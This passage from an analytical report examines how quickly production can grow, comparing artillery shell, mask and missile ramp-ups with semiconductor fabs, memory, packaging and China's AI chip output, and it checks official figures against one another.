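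The Army may next need to expand production of the guns themselves. One arsenal, at Watervliet in New York, makes all the Army's large howitzer barrels, and in 2024 it could not meet Ukraine's need for more than 30 a month of one type. In October 2026 the Army sought other manufacturers that could reach a rate of up to ten a month within three years, according to Military Times' *US Army seeks manufacturers for 155mm howitzer barrels amid boost in demand* (2026).

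### Forges and powder in Europe

Rheinmetall, a German arms maker, built an artillery shell factory at Unterlüß in Lower Saxony. UNN's *The new Rheinmetall plant has already delivered tens of thousands* (2026) puts the construction time at 15 months. Centrum.cz's *Němci postavili obří továrnu na dělostřelecké granáty za rekordních 15 měsíců* (2026) gives the same figure, but dates the ground-breaking to February 2024 and the opening to August 2025, which is 18 months. Either construction time is fast for Europe. Rheinmetall expects the plant to make 140,000 shells in 2026 and to reach its full capacity of 350,000 a year in 2027, about three years after work began.

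Shells also need propellant. Its main ingredient is nitrocellulose, which European makers produce from cotton fibres that came largely from China. Chinese exports of these fibres have shrunk in recent years. Rheinmetall says it now has about four years' supply in reserve. It plans to more than double its powder output, but only by 2028, according to Digi24's *Efectele reînarmării Europei*.

France made 30,000 artillery shells in 2022, makes about 60,000 a year now and aims to make 150,000 in 2029. On 12 November 2026 the government ordered the expansion of the plant that fills and finishes them. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armement : la France veut multiplier sa production d'obus par cinq* (2026) reports that the only French company able to forge the shell bodies had gone into receivership two weeks earlier. Germany has added forging capacity, but the new line described in Großwald's *Diehl Opens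 a DiNa 155mm Shell-Body Line at Röthenbach for Nammo's Round* (2026) started its pilot series only in October 2026, more than four and a half years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

Some of the delay came from a lack of orders. Andrius Kubilius, the EU's defence commissioner, complained soon after taking office in late 2024 that governments were ordering too little for companies to expand, according to the Kyiv Independent's *EU to produce 2 million artillery shells in 2025*. American aircraft makers had held back from expanding for a similar reason in 1940.

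### Russian arms production

Russia extended working hours more than the United States or Europe did. A law of July 2022 let the government require overtime, night shifts and weekend work from companies that supply the armed forces, and many arms plants moved to two or three shifts. In February 2024 President Putin said that the arms industry had added 520,000 workers in a year and a half.

The labour market soon tightened because the army was recruiting hundreds of thousands of men a year with large signing bonuses and many other Russians had emigrated. Official unemployment fell from about 4% before the invasion to 2.3% at the end of 2024. Average pay rose about 18% in 2024, before adjusting for inflation, as arms plants, the army and civilian employers competed for the same workers. By then ministers were publicly saying that arms plants could not find enough skilled staff.

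Russia's tank output appeared to surge, but most of the tanks were old. The Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, estimated that Russia produced 123 tanks in the last quarter of 2022 and 387 in the second quarter of 2024. The Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, estimated early in 2024 that Russia was delivering about 1,500 tanks a year and that roughly 80% were refurbished vehicles from Soviet-era stores, which leaves about 300 newly built tanks a year.

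Refurbishing is quicker because the plant starts with a finished hull and turret, but it still takes skilled labour, and many vehicles need new sights and electronics. It also uses up a stock that Russia cannot replace nearly as fast, and the vehicles in the best condition tend to go first. Russian repair shops also took barrels from stored guns, because few plants can forge new ones. A forecaster who counted all 1,500 tanks as production would overestimate fivefold what the factories could deliver once the stores were empty. The same caution applies to Huawei's use of stockpiled foreign memory.

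Estimates for artillery shells vary more. For 2024, the estimate is about two million shells of the two main calibres based on figures from the Royal United Services Institute, while NATO officials put the total at about three million. Western governments often cite the higher figure, but the two estimates may not cover the same ammunition.

### China's masks

In February 2020 China expanded mask production far faster than any arms programme of the period expanded its output. It was making roughly 10 million masks a day on 1 February and, according to its economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, 116 million a day by 29 February.

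The official figures also allow a rough split of the twelvefold rise in output. At the start of the month, China's plants had the capacity to make about 21 million masks a day but were running at less than half of that, because workers were away for the Lunar New Year or in quarantine. Bringing them back and running the machines without pause multiplied output by about 2.3, while new machines multiplied capacity by about 5.2, to 110 million masks a day. The twelvefold figure depends a good deal on its starting date, since capacity grew only about fivefold over the month.

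Capacity could grow that fast because a mask machine is simple. It draws fabric from rolls, folds it, cuts it and welds on the ear loops. Companies with engineers and clean workshops could build or buy these machines. The carmaker BYD said in mid-March that it was making five million masks a day, about a month after it started. The government also promised to buy any surplus, so companies did not have to fear idle lines.

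The supply of filter fabric then limited production. The middle layer of a medical mask is melt-blown fabric, made by forcing molten plastic through rows of very fine nozzles. The equipment for this is much harder to build than a mask machine, and the price of the fabric rose more than tenfold. Sinopec, the state oil company, opened its own fabric lines from early March. Some of the counted mask output was also useless to hospitals. In late March, the Netherlands recalled about 600,000 Chinese masks that did not filter properly.

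### Complexity and earlier orders

States expanded mask production in weeks but took years to expand shell production, largely because forging presses and explosives plants are harder to build than mask machines. But when Loidolt (2025) compared four types of American missiles between 2022 and 2024 in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, production of the most complicated type had grown fastest.

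The Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile from 1981, did worst. The Pentagon signed a contract within 20 days of receiving the money, but it had not bought a Stinger for 18 years. Some parts of the seeker, which guides the missile, were no longer sold, so engineers had to redesign them. Most of the people who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. As a result, the idle production line did not provide a quick initial increase in output. The manufacturer first hoped to restart production in 2023 and later expected no deliveries before mid-2026.

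The maker of the Javelin anti-tank missile wanted to double output but raised it only 14%, because it was short of workers, test equipment and above all rocket motors. The Javelin's official surge rate, the kind of figure CSIS had to rely on, fell after the invasion and clearly depended on suppliers. Output of the GMLRS rocket rose 40%, and that of the PAC-3 MSE, a missile that shoots down other missiles, more than doubled.

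Loidolt attributes the successful increases to the Army's steady orders before the war. The Army bought over 1,000 PAC-3 MSEs between 2015 and 2021, and the manufacturer began enlarging its plant in 2019. The GMLRS manufacturer had started to bring in a second supplier of rocket motors by 2021. This explanation fits the details better than complexity does, though four hand-picked cases cannot prove a rule. It also makes the PAC-3 a doubtful example of a surge, since most of the growth would probably have come without the war. Before the invasion, the company already planned to reach 500 a year, and the war raised that to 550, somewhat earlier than the company had expected.

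How quickly a plant can expand depends partly on its earlier orders, which makes its expansion harder for outsiders to forecast. Its machines and floor space look much the same whether its suppliers are active or have closed, but closed suppliers can delay expansion by several years.

### How far to trust official figures

European officials have mostly announced capacity and said less about output. DW's *EU plans 'war economy' bullet production to aid Kyiv* reported that in 2023 the EU's industry commissioner, Thierry Breton, promised capacity for a million shells a year within 12 months but would not say what the current capacity was. Outsiders therefore could not check how much of the million was new. The Commission declared the target met in January 2024.

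That claim is hard to reconcile with a later one. In August 2025 NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said that Europe's capacity was six times what it had been two years earlier and would reach two million by the end of the year, according to Ukrinform's *Europe boosts ammunition output sixfold*. His figures imply a capacity of at most about 330,000 in mid-2023, which would have had to triple in the next five months for the Commission to be right as well. Rutte and the Commission may have counted different ammunition or different countries, but neither figure is a reliable base for calculating a growth rate.

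*Europe actively scales up 155mm shell production, continues supplies to Ukraine* (Interfax-Ukraine, 2026) reports that by February 2026 Kubilius was describing two million shells a year as production already reached. Three months earlier, the European Commission (2025) had still called that figure an objective for capacity. Production can be far below capacity, as at the Unterlüß plant, which will make 40% of its designed output in its first full year.

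President Trump blurred the same distinction in November 2026 when he said that the United States was making more munitions than ever. Gulf News' *Trump says the US is 'building more weapons than ever'* found that the contracts behind the claim were for capacity still under construction. The contracts would raise PAC-3 output from about 600 a year to 2,000 by 2030, with rocket motors again the main constraint.

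The American shell figures are more credible because the Inspector General reviewed the programme and published a number lower than the Army's own figure from the year before. Russia and China publish no comparable audit of their arms plants. For Russia, outside analysts can at least use satellite photographs to count the old tanks left in open storage yards and estimate how many have been removed.

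## How fast chip production can grow

Chip plants already run day and night, but an existing plant can still increase its output by using machines that are idle for lack of orders, postponing maintenance or improving its yield. Any further growth has to come from converting lines that now make something else, or from adding new machines and eventually new buildings.

### The margin left in a running fab

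A fab's utilisation is the number of wafers it processes divided by the number it was designed to process. Filling a plant that runs at utilisation u raises its output by:

Gain = (1 ÷ u) − 1

Filling TSMC's 3-nanometre lines raised their output by 43%, because they started at about 70% of capacity. From 90%, the gain would have been only 11%. CNAS reports that the lines were full by late 2025, while The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* forecasts that they will pass 100% only in the second half of 2026. Both rely on the research firm SemiAnalysis, and by either account TSMC had no spare capacity left on these lines by the end of 2026.

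Utilisation can exceed 100% because designed capacity includes time for maintenance and for machines that are waiting for work. Besides postponing maintenance, TSMC has moved some production steps to other fabs. But a very full plant takes longer over each wafer. In the simplest model of a queue, the wait at a machine is:

Average wait = processing time × u ÷ (1 − u)

In a simple queueing model, the wait is 2.3 times the processing time at 70% utilisation and nine times at 90%. Fabs schedule their work far better than this model assumes, but their queues also lengthen as they fill up, so they gain the last few per cent of output partly by delivering later.

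Improving yield can add little output in mature processes. 周 reports in *台積電法說四大焦點 穩定軍心* that more than 98% of TSMC's largest advanced packages work, so perfect packaging would add at most about 2%. All these gains are small next to the shortage. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said that demand for its advanced processes was about three times what it could produce.

### How long one wafer takes

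An advanced logic wafer takes roughly three to four months to make, going through more than a thousand steps in the fab. Memory wafers take about as long, and HBM needs several more weeks for stacking and testing. Turning a finished wafer into working compute takes another three to five months. A chip started today will therefore start running in a data centre in about six to nine months, even if every machine and building is ready. A fab can rush a few urgent batches by moving them to the front of each queue, but it cannot do this for every batch.

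The long production time also means that a fab holds a large stock of unfinished wafers:

Wafers in progress = wafers started per month × months in the fab

TSMC could process 160,000 to 175,000 3-nanometre wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15%* (2026). Each wafer takes three to four months to process, so TSMC's fabs would have held roughly 500,000 to 700,000 unfinished wafers. A state that took over such a fab would receive several months of output from its unfinished wafers, but these would mostly hold chips that earlier customers had designed, and the fab could not turn a half-made phone chip into an AI chip.

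### Converting lines from phones to AI

A production line that switches from phone chips to AI chips is the nearest equivalent to the car factories that switched to aircraft in 1942. The chip line's switch is much easier, because both kinds of chip can use the same machines. The fab changes the masks, the patterned plates that define each layer of the circuit. If the masks for the AI chip already exist, the switch can begin with the next wafer, and the first AI chips come off the line three to four months later.

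SemiAnalysis calculates that a quarter of the 3-nanometre wafers now used for phones could make about 700,000 of Nvidia's Rubin chips or 1.5 million of Google's TPUv7 chips, according to The Decoder. At that rate, all the phone wafers could make about 2.8 million Rubin chips. That is nearly half the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, though the extra Rubin chips would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and packaging.

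Much of this conversion is already happening without a government order. Expensive memory has reduced phone sales, and AI companies are taking the wafers that phone makers no longer need. SemiAnalysis expects AI's share of TSMC's 3-nanometre output to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. If total output stayed the same, this would give AI companies over 40% more wafers. A state that waited until 2027 to redirect the rest could then increase their supply by only another 16%.

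TSMC is also converting 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan to 3-nanometre production, as TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reported in April 2026. The conversion requires some different machines and leaves less capacity for 5-nanometre chips, which include many AI server processors.

For memory makers, the equivalent step is to switch lines to HBM. Samsung planned to raise its HBM capacity from 170,000 to 250,000 wafers a month during 2026, according to *Samsung, SK hynix dramatically scaling up HBM production to meet rising demand* (Lee, 2026). The brokerage KB Securities expected Samsung's HBM shipments, measured in bits, to triple that year. To triple shipments with 47% more capacity, Samsung would have to ship about twice as much HBM per wafer of capacity, which suggests that it had not been using its HBM lines fully in 2025.

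By August, Korean makers had moved some production from HBM back to ordinary memory, whose price had risen even faster, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix pour fresh investment into aging China factories*. A government that wanted AI chips could forbid such a switch.

### Samsung's conversion in Xi'an

In November 2026 the Seoul Economic Daily reported that Samsung would raise monthly production at its second plant in Xi'an, China, from about 10,000 wafers to 50,000 within a year. This expansion would not increase the number of AI chips that can be made, because the plant makes NAND flash, which stores data in servers and phones, rather than the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used in AI chips.

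The fivefold increase also applies only to Samsung's newest flash chips, V9. The plant can already process 50,000 wafers a month, mostly for older chips, according to IT之家's *三星拟扩大西安工厂先进 NAND 产能、升级 V9 闪存产线，扩大面向 AI 数据中心的 eSSD 供应*, which relays the Korean report. Samsung would install a new line for about 20,000 wafers a month and convert 20 to 30% of an older one. The machines are due in February 2027, and the work should be finished that November.

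These parts do not add up to 50,000. If the older line now handles about 40,000 wafers a month, converting 20 to 30% of it yields 8,000 to 12,000. With the new line and the existing 10,000, the total is about 40,000. Reuters gave that figure as the target for December 2027 in an October report, which The Straits Times carried as *Samsung, SK Hynix upgrading China plants to make more advanced chips*. Samsung told Reuters that it was not expanding production capacity. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times presents the fivefold rise as growth in the plant's output. But it expects Samsung's two Xi'an plants to reach a combined total of about 100,000 wafers a month, and IT之家 gives that figure as their current capacity.

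Even with no extra wafers, the plants would produce more storage, because V9 chips have 286 layers of memory cells and the chips they replace have 128. An inspector who counted only wafers would miss this growth.

The previous conversion at Xi'an was much slower. According to TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm, Samsung began replacing its 128-layer chips with 236-layer ones in 2023 and completed the investment only on 30 March 2026. Output fell during the conversion, as TrendForce's *Samsung Xi’an NAND Output Reportedly Dips 5%–6% Amid 200+ Layer Shift* (2026) describes, because machines are out of use while engineers replace or adjust them. Weak demand probably explains part of the delay. In January 2025 Samsung was cutting production at Xi'an from about 200,000 wafers a month to 170,000 because of a glut, according to SemiMedia's *Samsung cuts NAND flash production, monthly output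 reduced to 170,000 wafers* (2025).

One year is therefore plausible for a well-funded partial conversion, but optimistic for a whole plant. Samsung also needs annual American licences for some of the equipment.

### Installing machines in a finished building

An unfinished chip plant can be latent capacity. SK Hynix started a second flash plant in Dalian, China, around 2021, then left it unfinished for years because of a memory glut and American export controls. It resumed work in 2026 and expects the first machines that year and production in 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily. The plant would add 40,000 to 60,000 wafers a month. Satellite photographs could reveal such a building years before it produced anything, but they could not show when its owner would equip it.

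Equipping a finished fab building takes about a year. TSMC was installing machines at its second Arizona plant in October 2026 and expected production in the third quarter of 2027, according to the results-call transcript in 张's *台积电法说会*. Samsung was equipping the second phase of its second Xi'an plant in early 2021, and the plant reached full production in March 2022, according to SemiMedia's *Samsung's second NAND flash fab in Xi'an completes expansion* (2022).

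### Building new fabs

Wei says a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production, and SemiWiki quotes him as adding that there are "no shortcuts". The plants below have published dates, but companies count from different starting points, so the intervals are only roughly comparable.

| Plant | Start | First volume production | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
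| Samsung Xi'an 2, China | Investment announced August 2017 | March 2020 | 31 months |
| Samsung P5, South Korea | Construction began November 2025 | Planned for 2028 | 26 to 37 months |
| TSMC extra 3-nanometre fab, Taiwan | Announced October 2026 | Planned for first half of 2028 | 15 to 20 months |
| TSMC Arizona 2, United States | Announced December 2022 | Planned for third quarter of 2027 | 55 to 57 months |

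The Xi'an dates come from Blocks and Files' *Samsung opens fifth gen flash memory plant in China* (2020). The plant started at 20,000 wafers a month and needed two more years and a second phase to reach 130,000.

According to an industry article that CNAS cites, building a fab takes twice as long and costs twice as much in the United States as in Taiwan. The table shows a larger gap, but Arizona was a new location for TSMC, while the Taiwanese fab will join a large existing cluster. TSMC also does not always announce a fab when construction starts. In April 2026 it announced another Taiwanese fab that would be in production by the first half of 2027, which is possible only if construction was already well advanced. A forecaster counting from the announcement would wrongly conclude that TSMC can build a fab in about a year.

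Skilled workers matter most during construction, the installation of machines and the first months of production. TSMC postponed its first Arizona plant from 2024 to 2025 because it could not find enough specialists to install the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan. After installation, engineers have to find the causes of defects before a new line reaches a good yield. Woo reports in *Samsung Electronics Nears Full Operation of Xi'an Plant 2 in China* that Samsung was hiring more local engineers as its second Xi'an plant approached full operation.

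A finished fab needs few people for its output. Samsung's first Xi'an plant had about 3,300 employees in 2020, and by 2022 it was making 120,000 wafers a month. A government could not raise output much by sending thousands of new recruits. It could transfer experienced engineers to a new plant, but that would harm the plants they left.

### Lithography, memory and packaging

Lithography machines print the circuit pattern on the wafer. The most advanced use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The number of wafers they can handle is:

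Wafers per month = machines × exposures per hour × hours run ÷ exposures per wafer

A recent EUV machine can expose roughly 200 wafers an hour, and a 3-nanometre wafer needs about 20 exposures. If the machine works at that speed for 70% of a 730-hour month, it can handle about 5,100 wafers. A fab that makes 50,000 wafers a month therefore needs about ten EUV machines, as well as hundreds of other machines for etching, deposition and inspection.

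ASML sold 44 EUV machines in 2024. By the same arithmetic, that is enough for about 225,000 3-nanometre wafers a month, more than TSMC's entire 3-nanometre capacity in mid-2026. But memory makers and TSMC's competitors also buy these machines, and newer processes need more exposures per wafer. Even so, lithography was probably not the tightest limit in 2026. CNAS gives the years needed to build clean rooms as a main reason chip production responds slowly. Equipment could become the tightest limit if many new buildings were ready at once, and TSMC already described its supply as tight in October 2026.

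HBM production depends mostly on memory fab capacity, because HBM uses a lot of wafer area per gigabyte and each new generation of AI chips carries more of it. CNAS notes that improvements in memory density have also stalled over the past decade, so making more memory now requires more wafers.

Packaging has grown faster than wafer production. Its machines don't have to be as precise as a logic fab's, and TSMC can outsource some of the work. But packages are getting bigger. TSMC's largest now cover 5.5 times the area that a lithography machine exposes at once, and it plans packages that cover 14 times that area for 2028, according to 周. Each of those will need about two and a half times as much packaging area, so the same plant will complete far fewer of them, though each will hold more processors and memory.

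The main limit on AI computing capacity has changed since 2023. According to CNAS, packaging held back AI chip production in 2023, and electricity for data centres was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025. In 2026 the main constraint was chips, with logic wafers and memory both scarce. Constraints differed between companies. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, while OpenAI said in early 2026 that its constraint had shifted from power to chips.

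A limit on chip production can ease without going away for good. SemiAnalysis called packaging "tight but easing" in 2026, yet analysts reportedly cut their forecast for Google's AI chips that year from four million to three million because of packaging constraints. According to *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026), TSMC was short of 3-nanometre, 2-nanometre and packaging capacity at the same time in September.

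### The shortage in late 2026

The shortage worsened during 2026. In April, Wei said that supply would not meet demand until 2027. By October, TSMC expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (박, 2026). TSMC planned to more than double its 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, but customers had already booked that process through 2028.

Memory was even scarcer. The contract price of a common 16-gigabit memory chip rose from about $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026, according to Sözcü's *Parasını verseler de alamayacaklar*. DonanımHaber's *Samsung'un bellek üretim kapasitesi 2029'a kadar doldu* reports that Samsung had sold all its HBM capacity for 2027 and that the large makers could meet only an estimated 60 to 70% of demand. In late October, Samsung and SK Hynix said the shortage could last for years, according to Wang's (2026) *Samsung,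 SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*.

TrendForce is more optimistic and expects memory prices to steady in the second half of 2027 and fall in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*. Memory makers have an interest in predicting a long shortage because it encourages customers to sign long contracts at high prices. But TrendForce and the memory makers disagree mainly about demand. TrendForce thinks high prices have already driven away buyers of phones and computers, but like the memory makers, it expects little additional supply before 2028. Samsung told investors in July that it would not add much wafer capacity before that year.

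### What a government could speed up

Part of the shortage arose because TSMC and the large memory makers invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even though AI spending was rising. They had reason to be careful, because customers had ordered more chips than they needed during the pandemic and makers had expanded just before demand fell. Earlier cycles of this kind had reduced the memory industry from more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s to three. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in January 2026 that he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real. TSMC has sent its own staff to check that American data centres are under construction and will have power.

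A government could remove much of this caution by paying for plants or promising to buy their output, as the United States did for aircraft in the 1940s. Large customers are already making similar commitments. Samsung is moving 60 to 70% of its memory capacity into binding multiyear contracts (Chen, *Samsung*, 2026). TSMC plans to invest $60 to 64 billion in 2026, up from about $41 billion in 2025 (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*).

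Funding is slow to increase chip supply because plants take years to build. A guarantee in 2023 could have produced more chips by 2026, but one made in late 2026 would do little for supply before 2028. A guarantee also leaves someone to bear the loss if demand falls. Howell (2026) warns in *Beyond the Memory Cycle* that the current expansion could end in overcapacity, which a government might accept in order to have spare plants.

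Governments can shorten construction, but only by months in the cases on record. Changes to a building project on Samsung's site in Pyeongtaek usually need three to four months of approvals, and Lee reports that local officials are trying to reduce this for the P5 fab. Extra shifts can also speed up construction. A state could give a favoured plant priority for machines, but this would delay deliveries to other plants unless the toolmakers expanded too.

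Political aims can also slow expansion. In June 2026 Samsung and SK Hynix announced $518 billion of investment in a new chipmaking centre in south-western South Korea, according to PBS's *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (2026). The plan fits the government's wish to move industry away from Seoul, but the region lacks major industrial hubs. Building there will probably take longer than adding fabs to existing clusters, where suppliers and trained workers are already nearby.

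## China's state-directed chip expansion

China is trying to multiply its output of AI chips while other countries withhold the best machines for making them. In October 2022 the United States banned exports to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. The Chinese government has responded with money, purchasing rules and influence over which companies get scarce factory capacity. Its success depends mostly on three companies. SMIC makes logic wafers, Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips, and ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, is trying to produce HBM in quantity.

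### Output since 2023

SMIC's most advanced chips belong to the 7-nanometre class, the same generation as the A100. SMIC first made such chips in 2022, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. It printed each fine pattern in several passes on older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which takes more machine time and raises the risk of defects. SMIC's newest process in mass production fits about half as many transistors per square millimetre as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a teardown of a Huawei phone chip that found continued progress in density but a large gap in efficiency.

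The figures for 2026 and 2027 in this table are forecasts.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC's 7-nanometre-class capacity, wafers a month at year-end | – | 45,000 to 50,000 | 60,000 | 80,000 |
| Huawei Ascend chips | 507,000 | 200,000 to 812,000 | 1 to 2 million | 2 to 4 million |
| CXMT wafers a month used for HBM, at year-end | – | 5,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 |

**SMIC.** The capacity figures come from two 2025 SemiAnalysis reports, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* and *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*. Nikkei, a Japanese newspaper, later reported a much lower figure. Its sources put China's output of advanced wafers at less than 20,000 a month in February 2026, with a goal of 100,000 within one or two years, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). The figures may differ because SemiAnalysis counts installed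 capacity and Nikkei counts actual output. Even so, the starting point of China's expansion is uncertain by a factor of more than two.

SMIC gained some output by filling its plants. Its utilisation across all processes rose from an average of 75% in 2023 to 93.7% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. That alone raised output by about 25%. Little room remains. 박 (2026) reports in *웨이퍼 생산 예상치 뛰어넘어” 中 SMIC, AI 특수에 증설·인상 검토* that SMIC caps utilisation at about 95% and keeps the rest for research. A government could order SMIC to use the research capacity for production, but that would slow work on better processes. SMIC is also considering new machines for fabs with spare floor space.

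SMIC's expansion is large, but most of it is in older technology. It added capacity for 50,000 twelve-inch wafers a month in 2025 and planned another 40,000 in 2026, according to MForum.ru's *SMIC продолжит наращивать мощности по производству полупроводников на кремниевых пластинах* (2026). Its record revenue is also weak evidence of AI chip output. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said second-quarter growth came mostly from supporting parts for AI servers, such as power-management chips.

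Estimates of Huawei's Ascend chip output in 2025 range from the US Commerce Department's 200,000 to the 812,000 in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. The 2024 figure is a SemiAnalysis estimate cited in The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. The growth up to 2025 is weak evidence of what Chinese factories can produce, because TSMC made nearly three million Ascend dies in 2023 and 2024 for an intermediary that concealed that Huawei was the buyer.

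The lower estimates for 2025 now look doubtful. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire used 400,000 as his main assumption and 800,000 as a deliberately aggressive one. Estimates since then from Epoch AI and market researchers match the aggressive figure. The table's ranges for 2026 and 2027 are also McGuire's, and Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million for 2026 is in the middle of his range.

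**CXMT.** The HBM figures are SemiAnalysis estimates that Epoch AI uses in its model. They cover the wafers CXMT sets aside for HBM. The number of working memory stacks made from those wafers is less certain. CXMT's HBM3, the generation that Huawei's newest chip needs, was still in testing in 2026. Mass production that year was unlikely, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, which relays a Korean report.

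CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about seven times that of a year earlier, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. CXMT attributed the rise to more capacity, faster production and higher prices. Memory prices rose so steeply over the same months that they probably explain most of the increase.

### Why counts of chips mislead

The market research firm IDC counted 2.008 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, according to Baptista and Pan in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Nvidia supplied 678,000 of them, 44% fewer than a year earlier, and Huawei supplied 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Huawei would need to ship about 930,000 in the second half to reach Epoch AI's estimate for the year.

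By IDC's count, Huawei supplied nearly as many chips in China as Nvidia, 572,000 to 678,000, but it is unclear how their computing power compares because IDC did not specify which Nvidia models it counted. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to meet American export rules, has less than a sixth of the processing power of the H200, which is about as fast as an H100. Nvidia's chips would therefore amount to at most 113,000 H100-equivalents if all were H20s, and about 678,000 if all were H200s. Huawei's chips come to between 290,000 and 450,000, depending on the mix of models. Huawei may therefore have supplied anywhere from less than half as much compute as Nvidia to four times as much.

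The conversion also depends on the number format. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* places Huawei's Ascend 950PR between the H100 and H200 in performance, while Epoch AI rates the 950 at half an H100. The Ascend 950 performs about as many operations per second on 4-bit numbers as the H100 does on 8-bit numbers, but only half as many when both use 8 bits. Measured performance can also be lower than a chip's specifications imply. McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who found that the older Ascend 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, compared with about 80% according to its specifications.

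A forecast of five million chips for 2026 is harder to interpret. Global Times, citing other Chinese media, attributes it to TrendForce and says it represents growth of 83%, which would imply that Chinese designers shipped about 2.7 million high-end chips in 2025. But in the market table published by Tom's Hardware, subtracting Nvidia and AMD from the total of four million leaves only about 1.6 million for Chinese designers. Growth of 83% from that base would give about three million chips in 2026, rather than five million.

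The 83% and five million figures probably come from different forecasts. DonanımHaber's *Nvidia ve AMD’ye Çin’de şok* attributes the 83% to TrendForce but the five million to earlier predictions. Digital Citizen's *China’s Domestic Chip Shipments Could Reach 5 Million Units in 2026* compares the five million with roughly four million in 2025, the size of the whole Chinese market, including foreign chips. Five million Chinese chips is also implausible because, by IDC's count, Nvidia's competitors shipped 1.33 million in the first half of 2026 and would need to ship almost 3.7 million in the second.

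### From wafers to H100-equivalents

The number of chips that a supply of logic wafers can support is:

Chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per chip

About 143 of the Ascend 950's 400-square-millimetre dies fit on a wafer, excluding incomplete ones at the edge, and each chip needs two. Suppose SMIC makes 20,000 wafers a month for Huawei, which SemiAnalysis considers enough for millions of dies, and that 80% of finished packages work, as Epoch AI assumes for the 910C.

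Die yield is the most uncertain term. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* puts it at about 20% for Cambricon, another Chinese designer that uses SMIC. MForum.ru's *Китай нарастит производство передовых чипов в 5 раз за 2 года?* (2026) mentions a rumour of 30% for SMIC's 7-nanometre process. Epoch AI uses 70% as an example for a 137-square-millimetre phone die. The same defect density would give about 35% for a 400-square-millimetre die, so these figures are broadly consistent. At 35%, each wafer yields 50 good dies, enough for 25 chips, of which 20 survive packaging.

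| Die yield | Chips a year from 20,000 wafers a month | H100-equivalents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7 million | 1.4 million |
| 35% | 4.8 million | 2.4 million |
| 60% | 8.2 million | 4.2 million |

Tripling the yield triples logic output, but the finished chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 CXMT and a smaller company, XMC, will make enough HBM for only about 240,000 Ascend chips. That is about 120,000 H100-equivalents, or 5% of what the logic wafers could support at a 35% yield.

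Huawei can make more chips than this because it also uses other memory. The next table breaks down Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 by type of memory. The last column uses Epoch AI's conversion factors.

| Memory | Ascend model | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM obtained before 2026 | 910C | 430,000 | 340,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
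| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The foreign HBM obtained earlier accounts for nearly 40% of the compute, because the 910C is faster than its successor. Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. Huawei would then need about 670,000 additional Ascend 950s a year just to replace the compute this stock had supported. CXMT's growth will help only after a delay. Epoch AI allows five months between starting an HBM wafer and finishing a chip, so wafers started after July 2026 will not become chips until 2027.

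H100-equivalents also overstate what the 750,000 chips with slower memory can do. Epoch AI thinks Huawei designed them mainly for the first stage of answering a request, when a model reads the prompt. They are less suited to generating the reply, which requires much more frequent access to memory.

Analysts disagree about whether memory or logic is the tighter limit. Epoch AI names HBM, while Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, emphasise SMIC's wafers. Both can be right for different companies. Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend 950s would need about 4,500 wafers a month at a 35% yield, or 7,800 at 20%. Huawei also sells tens of millions of phones, and every ten million phone chips need roughly another 2,600 wafers a month. If Nikkei's figure of fewer than 20,000 wafers is correct, Huawei could use most of them. Other designers would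 then run short of wafers while Huawei itself was short of memory.

### How the state directs the expansion

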